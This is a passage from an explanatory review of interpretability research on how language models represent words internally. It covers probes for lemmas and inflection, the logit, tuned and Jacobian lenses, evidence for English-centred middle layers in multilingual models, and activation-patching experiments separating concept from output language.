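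The decline isn't always steady. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on the dictionary lemma fell from 94% to 69% halfway through the model, rose to 79% at three-quarters depth and ended at 73%. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, saw a similar dip when they trained probes to identify the exact token a model had just read. The token was hardest to identify around the middle layers, somewhat easier in later layers and harder again near the output.

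The figures for Llama 3.1 8B in English show what selectivity adds. The random-label scores here are the reported accuracy minus the reported selectivity.

| Property and depth | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary lemma, start | 86.4% | 86.7% | −0.3 |
| Dictionary lemma, halfway | 79.6% | 65.0% | 14.6 |
| Dictionary lemma, end | 74.9% | 63.2% | 11.7 |
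| Inflection, start | 91.2% | 87.1% | 4.1 |
| Inflection, halfway | 97.4% | 49.2% | 48.2 |
| Inflection, end | 96.2% | 46.5% | 49.7 |

At the start of the model, the probe learned random labels as well as it learned dictionary lemmas. If the hidden states grouped *walk* with *walked*, lemmas should be easier to learn, because what the probe learned about one form would help with the other. Random labels don't offer this help because they usually differ between the two forms. Halfway through the model, the probe was about 15 points more accurate on the real labels, which may mean that the middle layers group the forms of a word to some extent. Li and Subramani describe selectivity for the lemma as close to zero overall and attribute most of the accuracy in the early layers to surface correlations.

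The high scores on random labels suggest that most forms in the test data also appeared in training, because no probe could predict the random label of a form missing from its training data. Testing for abstractness requires a stricter split, such as training a probe on *walk* and *walks* and then testing it on *walked*.

The two properties are also hard to compare, because there are far more dictionary lemmas than types of inflection. Li and Subramani acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap. And inflection isn't the word-specific grammar that the second test requires, since whether a noun is plural depends mostly on what the speaker wants to say.

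Li and Subramani also tried to change a word's inflection inside the model by editing its hidden state, a technique known as steering. They took the average hidden state of words ending in *-ing*, subtracted the average for words ending in *-ed*, and added a scaled version of the difference to the state of a word like *jumped*. In nearly all models, steering changed the predicted inflection for 98 to 100% of test words at every layer.

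This result doesn't show that models use the information, because the prediction came from the probe. Li and Subramani didn't measure whether the model's own output changed, and they list this as a limitation. A high success rate is almost guaranteed, because adding the full difference moves the average *-ed* state exactly onto the average *-ing* state, and the probe has already learned to tell those two apart. The abstract also reports weaker steering in models that strongly compress their middle layers, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect rates in the appendix. The only clear exception in the appendix is DeBERTa V3 Large, which compresses its states gradually.

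### Where meaning is easiest to read

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten models for a much wider range of properties, using 9,966 English words. The properties were 58 measures collected by psychologists, including how common a word is, how early people learn it, how quickly they recognize it, how concrete its meaning is, and how pleasant it is (its valence). Five of the models were encoders such as BERT, in which each position can also draw on the text after it, and five were decoder-only models with up to 32 billion parameters.

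Most of these properties are scores rather than categories, so Tikhomirova and Wulff used $R^2$ instead of accuracy. $R^2$ is 1 if the probe predicts every score perfectly, 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average, and negative if it does worse. For the control, they shuffled the scores among the words, trained the probe again and subtracted the new $R^2$ from the original.

Frequency and other measures of usage were easiest to read in earlier layers, while concreteness, valence and social meaning were easiest to read in later ones. The order was similar across models, especially among models of the same type. None of the 58 properties was easiest to read in the final layer. That makes sense for a decoder-only model, whose final layer is used to predict the next token rather than to represent the current one.

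The way researchers obtain hidden states affects how sharply a property appears to be concentrated in a particular layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff gave the models each word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word ...?", and in 50 ordinary sentences, averaging the hidden states across those sentences. Selectivity peaked more sharply and in later layers when words appeared alone. With context, it was higher for every property and stayed at 80 to 90% of its maximum through much of the network. A reported peak at a certain layer may therefore reflect the method as much as the model.

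The choice between $R^2$ and selectivity also affects which layers rank best. Selectivity subtracts the $R^2$ obtained with shuffled scores, which was always negative (between −0.58 and −0.01), so selectivity is always higher than $R^2$. If $R^2$ is 0.60 at two layers, but shuffled scores give −0.05 at one and −0.30 at the other, the selectivities are 0.65 and 0.90, even though the probe predicts the real scores equally well at both. In the encoders, the last fifth of the layers contained 30% of the best layers by $R^2$ but only 7% by selectivity. That difference must come from the shuffled scores, since the two measures differ in nothing else.

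The broad order, from usage to meaning, holds despite these complications. It is roughly the order one would expect from a reader, who starts with a printed word and works out its meaning. In the theory of Levelt and colleagues, a speaker goes the other way, from a meaning to a form.

### Putting words together from tokens

A tokenizer may split a word into pieces, such as *nuage* into *nu* and *age*, and the model often has to combine them before it can do much with the word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of this process in *From Tokens to Words*. They made nonwords by shuffling tokens among 10,000 English words of two to four tokens, keeping typical endings such as *-ing* at the end. In Llama 2 7B, a simple probe at the last token distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, accuracy was only 61%.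 The model therefore seems to represent whether a word is complete, not just whether its pieces often occur together.

Kaplan and colleagues also split ordinary words artificially, such as *cats* into *ca* and *ts*, and checked whether the hidden state at *ts* came to resemble the model's embedding for *cats*. By layer 15, the whole word was the closest match in the vocabulary for more than 80% of the words tested. For words that have no token of their own, they inserted the hidden state into a prompt to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the whole word in 64% of cases, but for about 23% of these words, it failed with states from every layer. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that models have an "inner lexicon" that extends beyond their list of tokens.

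Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified which parts of the model combine the pieces of a split word. They compared the state at the end of a split word, near the top of Llama 2 7B, with the state for the same word as a single token. The model reconstructs *poor* well from *po* and *or*, but reconstructs *error* badly from *err* and *or*. Since the second piece is the same, any difference must come from the first. They then copied the output of one attention block from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this in the second layer moved the state 53% of the way towards the successful word, on average.

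They then used pairs that share their first piece, such as *folder* and *food*, which both begin with *fo*. Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the feed-forward network in the same layer closed 53%. It seems that attention brings in information about the earlier piece and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found the same two-step process in all twelve models they tested. The process took between one and ten layers, depending largely on how the model encodes token positions.

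The two papers disagree about what the feed-forward network does. Kaplan and colleagues think it retrieves a stored word. Busigin and Pinter scaled its output up and down, saw the result change smoothly, and concluded that the network composes the word continuously instead of looking it up. This evidence doesn't seem decisive, because weakening the output of a lookup could also have a gradual effect.

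Either way, the model forms a state that represents a whole word and depends little on where the tokenizer split it. This is a limited kind of abstractness. The experiments compare different ways of splitting the same spelling, so they don't show whether *nuage* and *nuages* share a state. The assembled word could be a purely written unit, much like the written node in Caramazza's model. The experiments also cover only words that the model has just read.

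### The word just read and the word to come

Li and Subramani trained their probe to identify the dictionary lemma of the current word, not the next one. When a model has read *c'est un* and is about to write *nuage*, the correct answer for such a probe at the last position is *un*. But if a lemma of *nuage* guides the model's choice of word, it has to be in the hidden states at that same position. Once *nuage* is in the text, the model is reading it, so a probe on *nuage* tests comprehension.

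The two words share one vector, and the balance between them changes with depth. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, followed this in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and uses the same vectors for its embedding and unembedding. At each layer, they checked whether the hidden state was closer to the token just read or to the one that came next in the text. Averaged over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, the switch happened at around layer 17. In one passage, the state at *musical* matched *musical* itself up to layer 20 and then *instrument*, the model's guess at the next word. (The text actually continued with *chord*.)

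After the switch, at three-quarters depth in the same model, Li and Subramani's probes could still identify the dictionary lemma of the word just read 79% of the time. A probe can learn to detect a faint trace of that word even when the state as a whole has come to resemble the next one. A probe on a late layer therefore measures production only if its target is the next word.

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, built models from two stacks of layers, one that stores the context and another that reads from it and predicts the next token. Kim then probed both stacks for the next token and measured the average error. The top of the context stack scored 4.8 to 5.4, about the same as a baseline that uses only the current token (5.24), while the prediction stack reached 3.5 to 3.7. Although the context stack had processed the same text, it contained little directly readable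 information about the next token. Kim's best design also predicted text better than an ordinary transformer that used the same amount of compute, so a model can evidently separate storing context from predicting without predicting worse. Ordinary transformers don't have this separation, and probes on them can easily mix up information about the context with information about the prediction.

A probe suited to the lemma question would use sentences that stop just before a noun, ideally after a word like *deux* that doesn't reveal the noun's gender. The model would continue each sentence, and the researcher would label the state at *deux* with the dictionary lemma or gender of the noun the model wrote. Some nouns would appear only in the test data, so the probe couldn't rely on memorized genders. Even then, a successful probe would show that the state contains this information, but not that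 the model uses it.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

The formula for the model's output makes it clear how a probe can find something that has no effect. When the model chooses between two tokens $a$ and $b$, the sum over the vocabulary cancels out, which leaves

$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = (w_a-w_b)\cdot h$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the unembedding vectors of the two tokens. Only the part of $h$ that lies along $w_a-w_b$ affects the choice. A probe isn't limited in this way, because it learns its own direction from the labels.

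Suppose a made-up state has just two numbers, and the first is 3 for a feminine noun and −3 for a masculine one. Suppose also that $a$ is *verte*, $b$ is *vert* and $w_a-w_b=(0,1)$. If $h=(3,-1)$, a probe that reads the first number will correctly classify the noun as feminine, but the formula gives −1, so the model scores the masculine *vert* higher. Changing the first number to −3 would reverse the probe's output without changing which form scores higher. In an earlier layer, the first number could still affect the model's output if a later layer used it, but nothing guarantees that one will.

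*Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined Pythia 6.9B at intermediate points in its training. It found that a probe could tell from the hidden state whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural before the model learned to choose the matching verb form. At that stage, the unembedding wasn't reading the information along the right direction.

Fully trained models show similar gaps. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) used a task with about 50 candidate answers. When the model answered wrongly, a probe on its final layer still found the right answer 74% of the time. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for the broader concept that a word falls under. Probes could often read this concept in Qwen3 14B, but changing the corresponding directions had little effect on the words the model predicted. In two Llama models, probes could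 read the concept and changing the directions was fairly effective. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a model uses what a probe finds.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the comparison within a single probe, which predicts whether Gemma 2 9B treats a statement as true. The study broke the probe's direction down into features, each a unit that responds to one interpretable property, and removed different groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

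A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the states for the parts of the image that contained objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those states, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. If language models behave similarly, a model could be using a lemma before *nuage* even if a probe finds none.

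## The logit lens: reading intermediate layers as words

The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. This gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, so researchers can see which words have the highest probability at a middle layer. The method needs no training, whereas a probe learns its own direction in a hidden state and may learn one that the model never uses.

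In multilingual models, the words that the logit lens reads from intermediate layers are often in a different language from the output. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found that when Llama 2 translates the French *fleur* ("flower") into Chinese, the English word *flower* is more probable than the Chinese word in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtakes it only near the end. Even if the model chooses an English word and then translates it, those two stages are not the ones in the theory of Levelt and colleagues, because *flower* is a complete word with its own spelling, not an abstract version of the Chinese one.

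### Applying the last step early

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in a post called *interpreting GPT*. For a hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ after layer $\ell$, the logit lens gives token $v$ the probability

$$P_\ell(v) = \frac{\exp\big(w_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big(w_u \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)}$$

where $w_v$ is the token's unembedding vector and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. At the final layer, this is simply the model's output. At an earlier layer, it is what the output would be if all the remaining layers added nothing.

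The result doesn't have to make sense because, as the post points out, each layer could rotate its vectors in some arbitrary way that later layers take into account. The model's output would be the same, but the lens would produce nonsense. In practice, layers add to a running sum, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. In GPT-2, the top tokens typically went from nonsense to words of the right part of speech or style, and then to better guesses. That looks a little like grammar becoming available before the word, but the evidence is a handful of examples, and the preceding text often determines the part of speech anyway.

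The lens works less well on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured certain tokens. At most depths, its average predictions differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. Part of the problem is that models represent the same feature somewhat differently at different layers.

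Belrose and colleagues' solution, the tuned lens, adjusts the state before decoding it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens gives each layer a matrix $A_\ell$, which converts that layer's directions into those of the final layer, and a vector $b_\ell$, which approximates what the later layers add on average. Training adjusts both to match the lens's probabilities to the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better.

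But this makes the tuned lens a poor tool for finding English in the intermediate layers of a model that is writing French. If the model writes *nuage*, the lens is trained to decode every earlier state as *nuage*, including any that are closer to *cloud*. Wendler and colleagues used the plain logit lens for this reason.

A newer method tries to correct for the differences between layers without aiming at the model's output in each particular case. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to a state affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, and averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

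$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Applying the unembedding to $J_\ell h$ then shows which words the state generally makes more likely, now or later in the text. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gave readable words at earlier layers than the logit lens did. It may not suit every model. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

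### How *cloud* can lead without being chosen

Suppose a model has only three tokens and its hidden states have two numbers each. It is about to write *nuage*, and we apply the lens, without rescaling, to a middle state (2, 1) and a later state (1, 2). To score a token, we multiply the matching numbers in its vector and the state, then add the products. The vector for *cloud* is (1, 0.2), so its score at the middle state is 1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2.

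| Token | Vector | Middle score | Middle probability | Later score | Later probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cloud* | (1, 0.2) | 2.2 | 59% | 1.4 | 26% |
| *nuage* | (0.4, 1) | 1.8 | 40% | 2.4 | 71% |
| *lemon* | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | 1% | −1.0 | 2% |

The English word leads first and the French word overtakes it, as in the experiments. Because the example is invented, we can define the first number as how strongly the state represents the concept CLOUD, and the second as the strength of its signal for French output. The middle state then has a clear concept and a weaker signal for French, while in the later state the signal for French is stronger than the concept. The model hasn't chosen an English word at any point. *Cloud* leads in the middle state only because its vector lies almost entirely along the direction for the concept.

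The state (2, 0), which has a meaning but no preference for French, would give *cloud* 76%. If the first number stood for the English word itself instead, every probability in the table would be the same. The lens can't tell these two cases apart. To do that, we would need to know how the state came about or what later layers do with it.

As in the earlier example of *vert* and *verte*, a state can also contain information that doesn't affect the scores. If we add a third number to each token's vector and set it to zero, the state (2, 1, 5) gives the same scores as (2, 1). If the 5 represented the noun's gender, the lens wouldn't show it.

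### English in the middle layers of Llama 2

English made up about 90% of Llama 2's training text, and Chinese only 0.13%. Wendler and colleagues tested the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt gave four words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth word to translate. In the repetition task, the model had to repeat a Chinese word. In the cloze task, it had to supply a missing word from a description, such as *ball* for something used to play soccer and basketball.

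Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could compare the two probabilities directly. They applied the lens at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to write the word. Most probing experiments in the previous section were on words the model had already read, so this experiment is closer to a test of production.

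In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word rose slowly, overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. All three model sizes showed this pattern. In the repetition task, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one, but when the word was French, German or Russian, the English word still rose first.

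Tokenization may explain part of that difference. All of the Chinese words were single tokens, but only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words were. If a tokenizer splits *nuage* into *nu* and *age*, the lens has to measure the probability of *nu*, which also begins unrelated words such as *numéro*. *Cloud* is a single token, so it can get a higher probability partly because of how the tokenizer divides words.

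To find out how much of a hidden state affects the lens at all, Wendler and colleagues defined a measure called token energy. It compares the angle between a state and the token vectors with the angles between the token vectors themselves:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_v \cos^2(h, w_v)}{\mathrm{mean}_{u,v} \cos^2(w_u, w_v)}$$

A low value means that most of the state points in directions that barely affect the next token. In the invented example, adding 5 as the third number leaves the scores unchanged but cuts $E(h)^2$ to a sixth. For translation into Chinese, measurements from the largest model, which has 80 layers, suggested three phases. The entropy in the table measures how widely the lens spreads its probability, and would be about 15 bits if every token were equally likely.

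| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language | Proposed phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None | Input space: the model combines tokens into words and larger units |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English | Concept space: the state represents a meaning |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese | Output space: the model turns the meaning into a token |

Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English tokens than to tokens of other languages because of the text the model was trained on. They don't think the model translates its input into English and then works from the translation.

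This interpretation is reasonable, but token energy doesn't prove it. It shows that most of a middle state isn't directed toward the next token, and the rest could be a concept, information about the context, or material for attention to use at later positions. The boundary at layer 40 is also uncertain, since the lens could fail in early layers only because those layers use different directions. The proposal goes directly from a concept to a token. If there were a lemma in between, the lens couldn't identify it, because it can only list tokens.

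### The semantic hub and the dominant language

The Llama 2 tasks were artificial and involved single words. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the pattern is much more general. The name comes from a theory of the brain in which one region combines meaning from sight, hearing and other sources. According to the hypothesis, a language model maps inputs with similar meanings to similar states in its middle layers, even when the inputs are in different languages, and the tokens closest to those states come from the model's main training language.

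The hypothesis has two parts, and Wu and colleagues tested each. For the first, they compared the hidden states of 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. In the middle layers, a sentence was more similar to its translation than to unrelated sentences. For the second, they applied the logit lens to Llama 3 as it processed 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English translation of the next token was more probable than the Chinese token.

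In Baichuan 2, whose main training language is Chinese, the pattern reversed, and English input produced Chinese tokens in the middle layers. In BLOOM, trained on a more even mix of languages, no language clearly dominated, and the top tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Belrose and colleagues had already found the logit lens unreliable on BLOOM, so one language may still dominate its middle layers. Translations still had similar states in BLOOM, which suggests that a model can have a space shared across languages even when the lens doesn't show English tokens.

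Some of the best evidence that a middle-layer token can stand for a meaning comes from code and images. At commas in Python lists, Llama 2's middle layers favoured the word *and*, although the program continued with a number or another item. In LLaVA, a model that also processes images, the closest token to a patch of plain colour was the name of that colour up to about a fifth of the time. These colour names are unlikely to be words the model was preparing to write, because it doesn't need to produce a word at each image patch.

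Later work has extended the comparison to models with other training languages:

- *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found English in the middle layers of Llama on Japanese tasks, but noticeable amounts of Japanese in Swallow, a version of Llama with further training in Japanese. In LLM-jp, trained on both languages, English was almost absent when the model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences.
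- *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to the first token of a model's written reasoning, and found that Qwen 3 shifted to English at earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese. It describes the lens as suggestive and not causal evidence.
- *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained a GPT-2 model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its features were still most multilingual in the middle layers, and the peak was in layers 5 and 6, as in a comparable model whose training text was 20% English.

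So a shared representation in the middle layers doesn't require English, and the tokens closest to it depend largely on the training text. The languages a model learns can still affect that representation, though. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models with the same architecture and training method that had learned English together with different second languages. The second language changed how English concepts related to one another, even after the study aligned the models' representations. A model's concept of a cloud may therefore depend somewhat on the languages it has learned, even if it isn't a word in any of them.

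### Has the model selected an English word?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the strongest claim for English in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They had four large models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual of the four. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English, while articles and prepositions rarely did in Aya and Llama. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B wrote about a boat on a lake, *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* appeared in English, but *le* and *du* did not.

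Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose the important words in a space centred on English. The missing articles seem to me to count against the simplest version of this conclusion.

If a model composed an English sentence and then translated it, the logit lens should show *the* as well as *water* in the intermediate layers. But a concept such as WATER has no article until the model puts it into a French or English phrase.

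Their second argument is that when they steered a model towards a topic such as animals, vectors from English text worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Wu and colleagues had earlier found that English words worked about as well as native ones for steering the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text. Both results show that later layers can use directions taken from English. They don't show that the model had selected an English word, because a model with more practice in English may produce cleaner vectors for the same concepts in that language.

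Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated the preference for English from the content of the sentence. They used activation patching, copying the last hidden state of one translation prompt into another, one layer at a time. In six of their comparisons, the first prompt asked for English and the second for a different language. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying the state from layer 16 switched most outputs to English and improved their match with the correct English translation by 28.5 points. A state from a prompt about a different sentence had the same effect. Using the right sentence began to help only at layer 17, where it improved the match by 36.1 points, compared with 31.8 for a different sentence.

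The state copied at layer 16 therefore pushed the model towards English but carried almost no information about what to say. Such a push could make English tokens score higher in the logit lens even if the model had not picked a particular word. Qian and Scherrer call it an English default because the model settled on specific other languages only around layer 24. They found the same order in Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1. "Default" may be too strong for this comparison, since the copied states came from prompts that explicitly asked for English.

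A more direct test would use distinctions that English lacks. German has *wissen* for knowing a fact and *kennen* for knowing a person, and French makes much the same distinction with *savoir* and *connaître*, but English uses *know* for both. A model that translated German into French through the English word alone would often confuse the French verbs. If it chose the right verb consistently, either its middle state would have to contain more than *know* or later layers would have to get the distinction from the German text.

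### Has the lens misread the state?

Alternatively, the English tokens may come mainly from the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a model of where each language's states tend to lie in the vector space. On questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two methods. On single-word translations, English was a strong competitor in Llama 2, a weaker one in Aya 23, and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

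Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right, because nobody knows the true language of a hidden state, or whether it has one. The alternatives to the logit lens are biased too. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, and the third method is trained on hidden states labelled with the language of the input, so it may mostly detect the input language. Even that method showed a temporary shift towards English in Aya 23. The logit lens probably exaggerates the role of English, but English does seem to play some role.

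In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed that the text used to fit a lens can strongly affect the language of the tokens it produces. They fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, and applied both to the same states in Ministral 3 8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt. Refitting a lens on more text in the same language changed the top token for at most 10% of prompts. The language of a fitted lens's tokens is therefore weak evidence about which language the model is computing in.

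He and colleagues then broke each token's score down into features that many tokens share. At one layer, the same feature contributed most to both of the different top tokens for up to 78% of prompts. For English and German lenses on Qwen 3.5 9B, the figure was 81%. The lenses often seem to produce different tokens from much the same content, which fits a shared concept better than a selected word.

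Interventions also show that lens readings are meaningful. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had thought of a sport and was about to name it, the Jacobian lens showed *Soccer*. Swapping the *Soccer* direction for the *Rugby* direction made the model answer "Rugby". In another experiment, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. *Orange* was the top token across a range of layers, and the sentence's next token appeared only in the last few. So a word that the lens shows in the middle layers can name something the model represents without being a candidate for the next token. A method called the Future Lens explores this possibility by looking for later tokens.

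Such words are not always English. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that when Qwen 3.6 27B processed ambiguous sentences, Chinese characters meaning roughly "what does this mean" became active and seemed to affect the processing. This result is preliminary, but we would expect it if the lens shows a model's concepts as whichever tokens are nearest to them.

The best current explanation for most of the English words that the lens shows in middle layers is that the model represents a concept close to the tokens of its main training language. Neither this concept nor a selected English word would be the lemma for *nuage*, because neither CLOUD nor *cloud* determines that *nuage* is masculine. One could use the lens to look for a lemma by comparing the probabilities of *vélo*, *vélos*, *bicyclette* and *bicyclettes* just before a model names a bicycle in French. If all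 four rise together, the state probably represents only the concept. If *vélo* and *vélos* both rise above the other two while the choice between singular and plural is still open, the model may have chosen a word before its form.

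## Activation patching: moving a concept without its language

Activation patching can show what later layers do with a hidden state, which the logit lens can't. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run (the source) into the same layer of the second (the target), and lets the second run continue. If the output changes in some respect, such as its language, the copied state contained information that later layers use.

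### From LEMON to BOOK

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B pairs of translation prompts that differed in almost everything but their layout. In one pair, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German *Buch* ("book"), and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French *citron* ("lemon"). Each prompt starts with five worked examples and ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token should begin the translation. The experiment replaces the state at that quotation mark:

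$$h^{(\ell)}_{\text{last}}(\text{target}) \leftarrow h^{(\ell)}_{\text{last}}(\text{source})$$

The rest of the target prompt is unchanged, so later layers can still attend to *citron* and the Chinese examples. Dumas and colleagues did this for one layer at a time and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the copied state | Most likely output | What the copied state supplied |
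|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | Lemon in Chinese | Neither language nor concept |
| 12 to about 16 | Lemon in Italian (*limone*) | The output language |
| About 17 to 31 | Book in Italian (*libro*) | The output language and the concept |

In the middle row, the copied state already specified Italian but did not yet contain BOOK, so later layers took the concept from *citron*, which was still in the prompt. In the first twelve layers, the state at the quotation mark seems to do little more than mark where the translation goes. Dumas and colleagues checked this with source prompts that paired random words in random languages, which leave the model nothing to translate. Copying early states from these prompts did not impair translation.

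The result shows that language and concept reach the last position at different depths, but not that the model represents them separately. Dumas and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that the model has a representation of BOOK that belongs to no language, and combines it with the output language later. The second is that the concept is always tied to a language, so the model would have a German version of BOOK and would need a separate mechanism for each pair of languages, such as German to Italian.

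### Averaging a concept over five languages

To decide between the hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues moved the intervention from the quotation mark to the word being translated. They copied the states at the end of *Buch* to the end of *citron*, from a chosen layer to the last. The model gave a high probability to "book" in Chinese, a combination the first experiment had not produced. This worked as long as the copying started at layer 15 or below. Above that layer, the state at the quotation mark already contained the concept from *citron*.

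Both hypotheses allow this result, but they differ on what should happen if the copied state is an average over several languages. The source prompts for this test had input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, each with a different output language. If every state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_{\text{BOOK}} + z_{\text{lang}_i}\right) = z_{\text{BOOK}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\text{lang}_i}$$

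If states from different languages share a concept part, averaging them should preserve the concept and mix only the language parts. Otherwise, the model shouldn't be able to translate from the average. In the experiment, the model translated better from the average than from a state from one language. Averaging over five different German-to-Italian prompts brought no such gain, so the improvement depends on mixing languages.

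Including Chinese among the five input languages slightly weakens the test, because the answer was also in Chinese. A fifth of the average therefore came from the word that the model had to write. The experiment with *Buch* alone doesn't have this problem, and later work on another model left out both languages of the target prompt.

The benefit of averaging also appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The gap between language and concept was less consistent. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, the middle outcome (lemon in Italian) was weaker, which suggests these models compute the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

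Dumas and colleagues also had the model define the averaged concepts. They gave it a prompt that listed words with short definitions and ended with a new word, and they replaced that word's states with the average for a different concept. A separate program scored how close the model's definition came to those in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. Definitions written from averaged states scored about as well as those the model wrote when it saw the actual word, and sometimes better. Scores were similar whether the states came from translation prompts or from other definition prompts. A similarity score is a coarse measure, but this is useful evidence that the state holds a meaning, because a definition requires more than the spelling of a translation.

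Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that the concept and the language are moved by different attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each attention block. The researchers copied the outputs of 80 heads in Llama 2 7B from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then wrote the source prompt's word, such as "child", but still in Chinese. When they copied the outputs of a differently chosen set of heads, the model kept the original word but wrote it in the source prompt's output language. Together with the averaging test, these results make it hard to argue that concept and language are inseparable.

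### Does the language always come first?

In translation, the output language reached the last position before the concept. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied prompts that ask for a fact and reported a different order. They also copied the state at the last position, always from an English prompt, and compared three kinds of pairs:

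- The source is "The capital of France is" and the target is "The language spoken in Germany is". States from middle layers lead to *Berlin*, which combines the source's question with the target's country. States from later layers lead to *Paris*.
- The source is "France's capital is" and the target is the Spanish for "The official language of France is". States from middle layers often lead to *París*, so they carry the question but not yet the English language.
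- The source and target ask the same question about different countries, in English and Spanish. States from somewhat later layers often lead to the target's answer in English, such as *London* where the Spanish prompt called for *Londres*.

In two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM, the last position therefore received the question first, then the language, and finally the answer. In mT5, which has one stack of layers for reading and another for writing, the question and the language arrived at about the same depth. Fierro and colleagues suggest this is because every writing layer can draw on the finished output of the reading stack, so the two need not arrive in sequence.

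In both tasks, the language came before the content of the word to be written, so the two orders conflict less than they seem to when both groups describe them as opposite. In factual recall, the question comes first, then the language, then the concept of the answer, *Paris*. In the translation experiment, both prompts gave the same instruction (to translate a word), so copying a state couldn't reveal when that instruction arrived.

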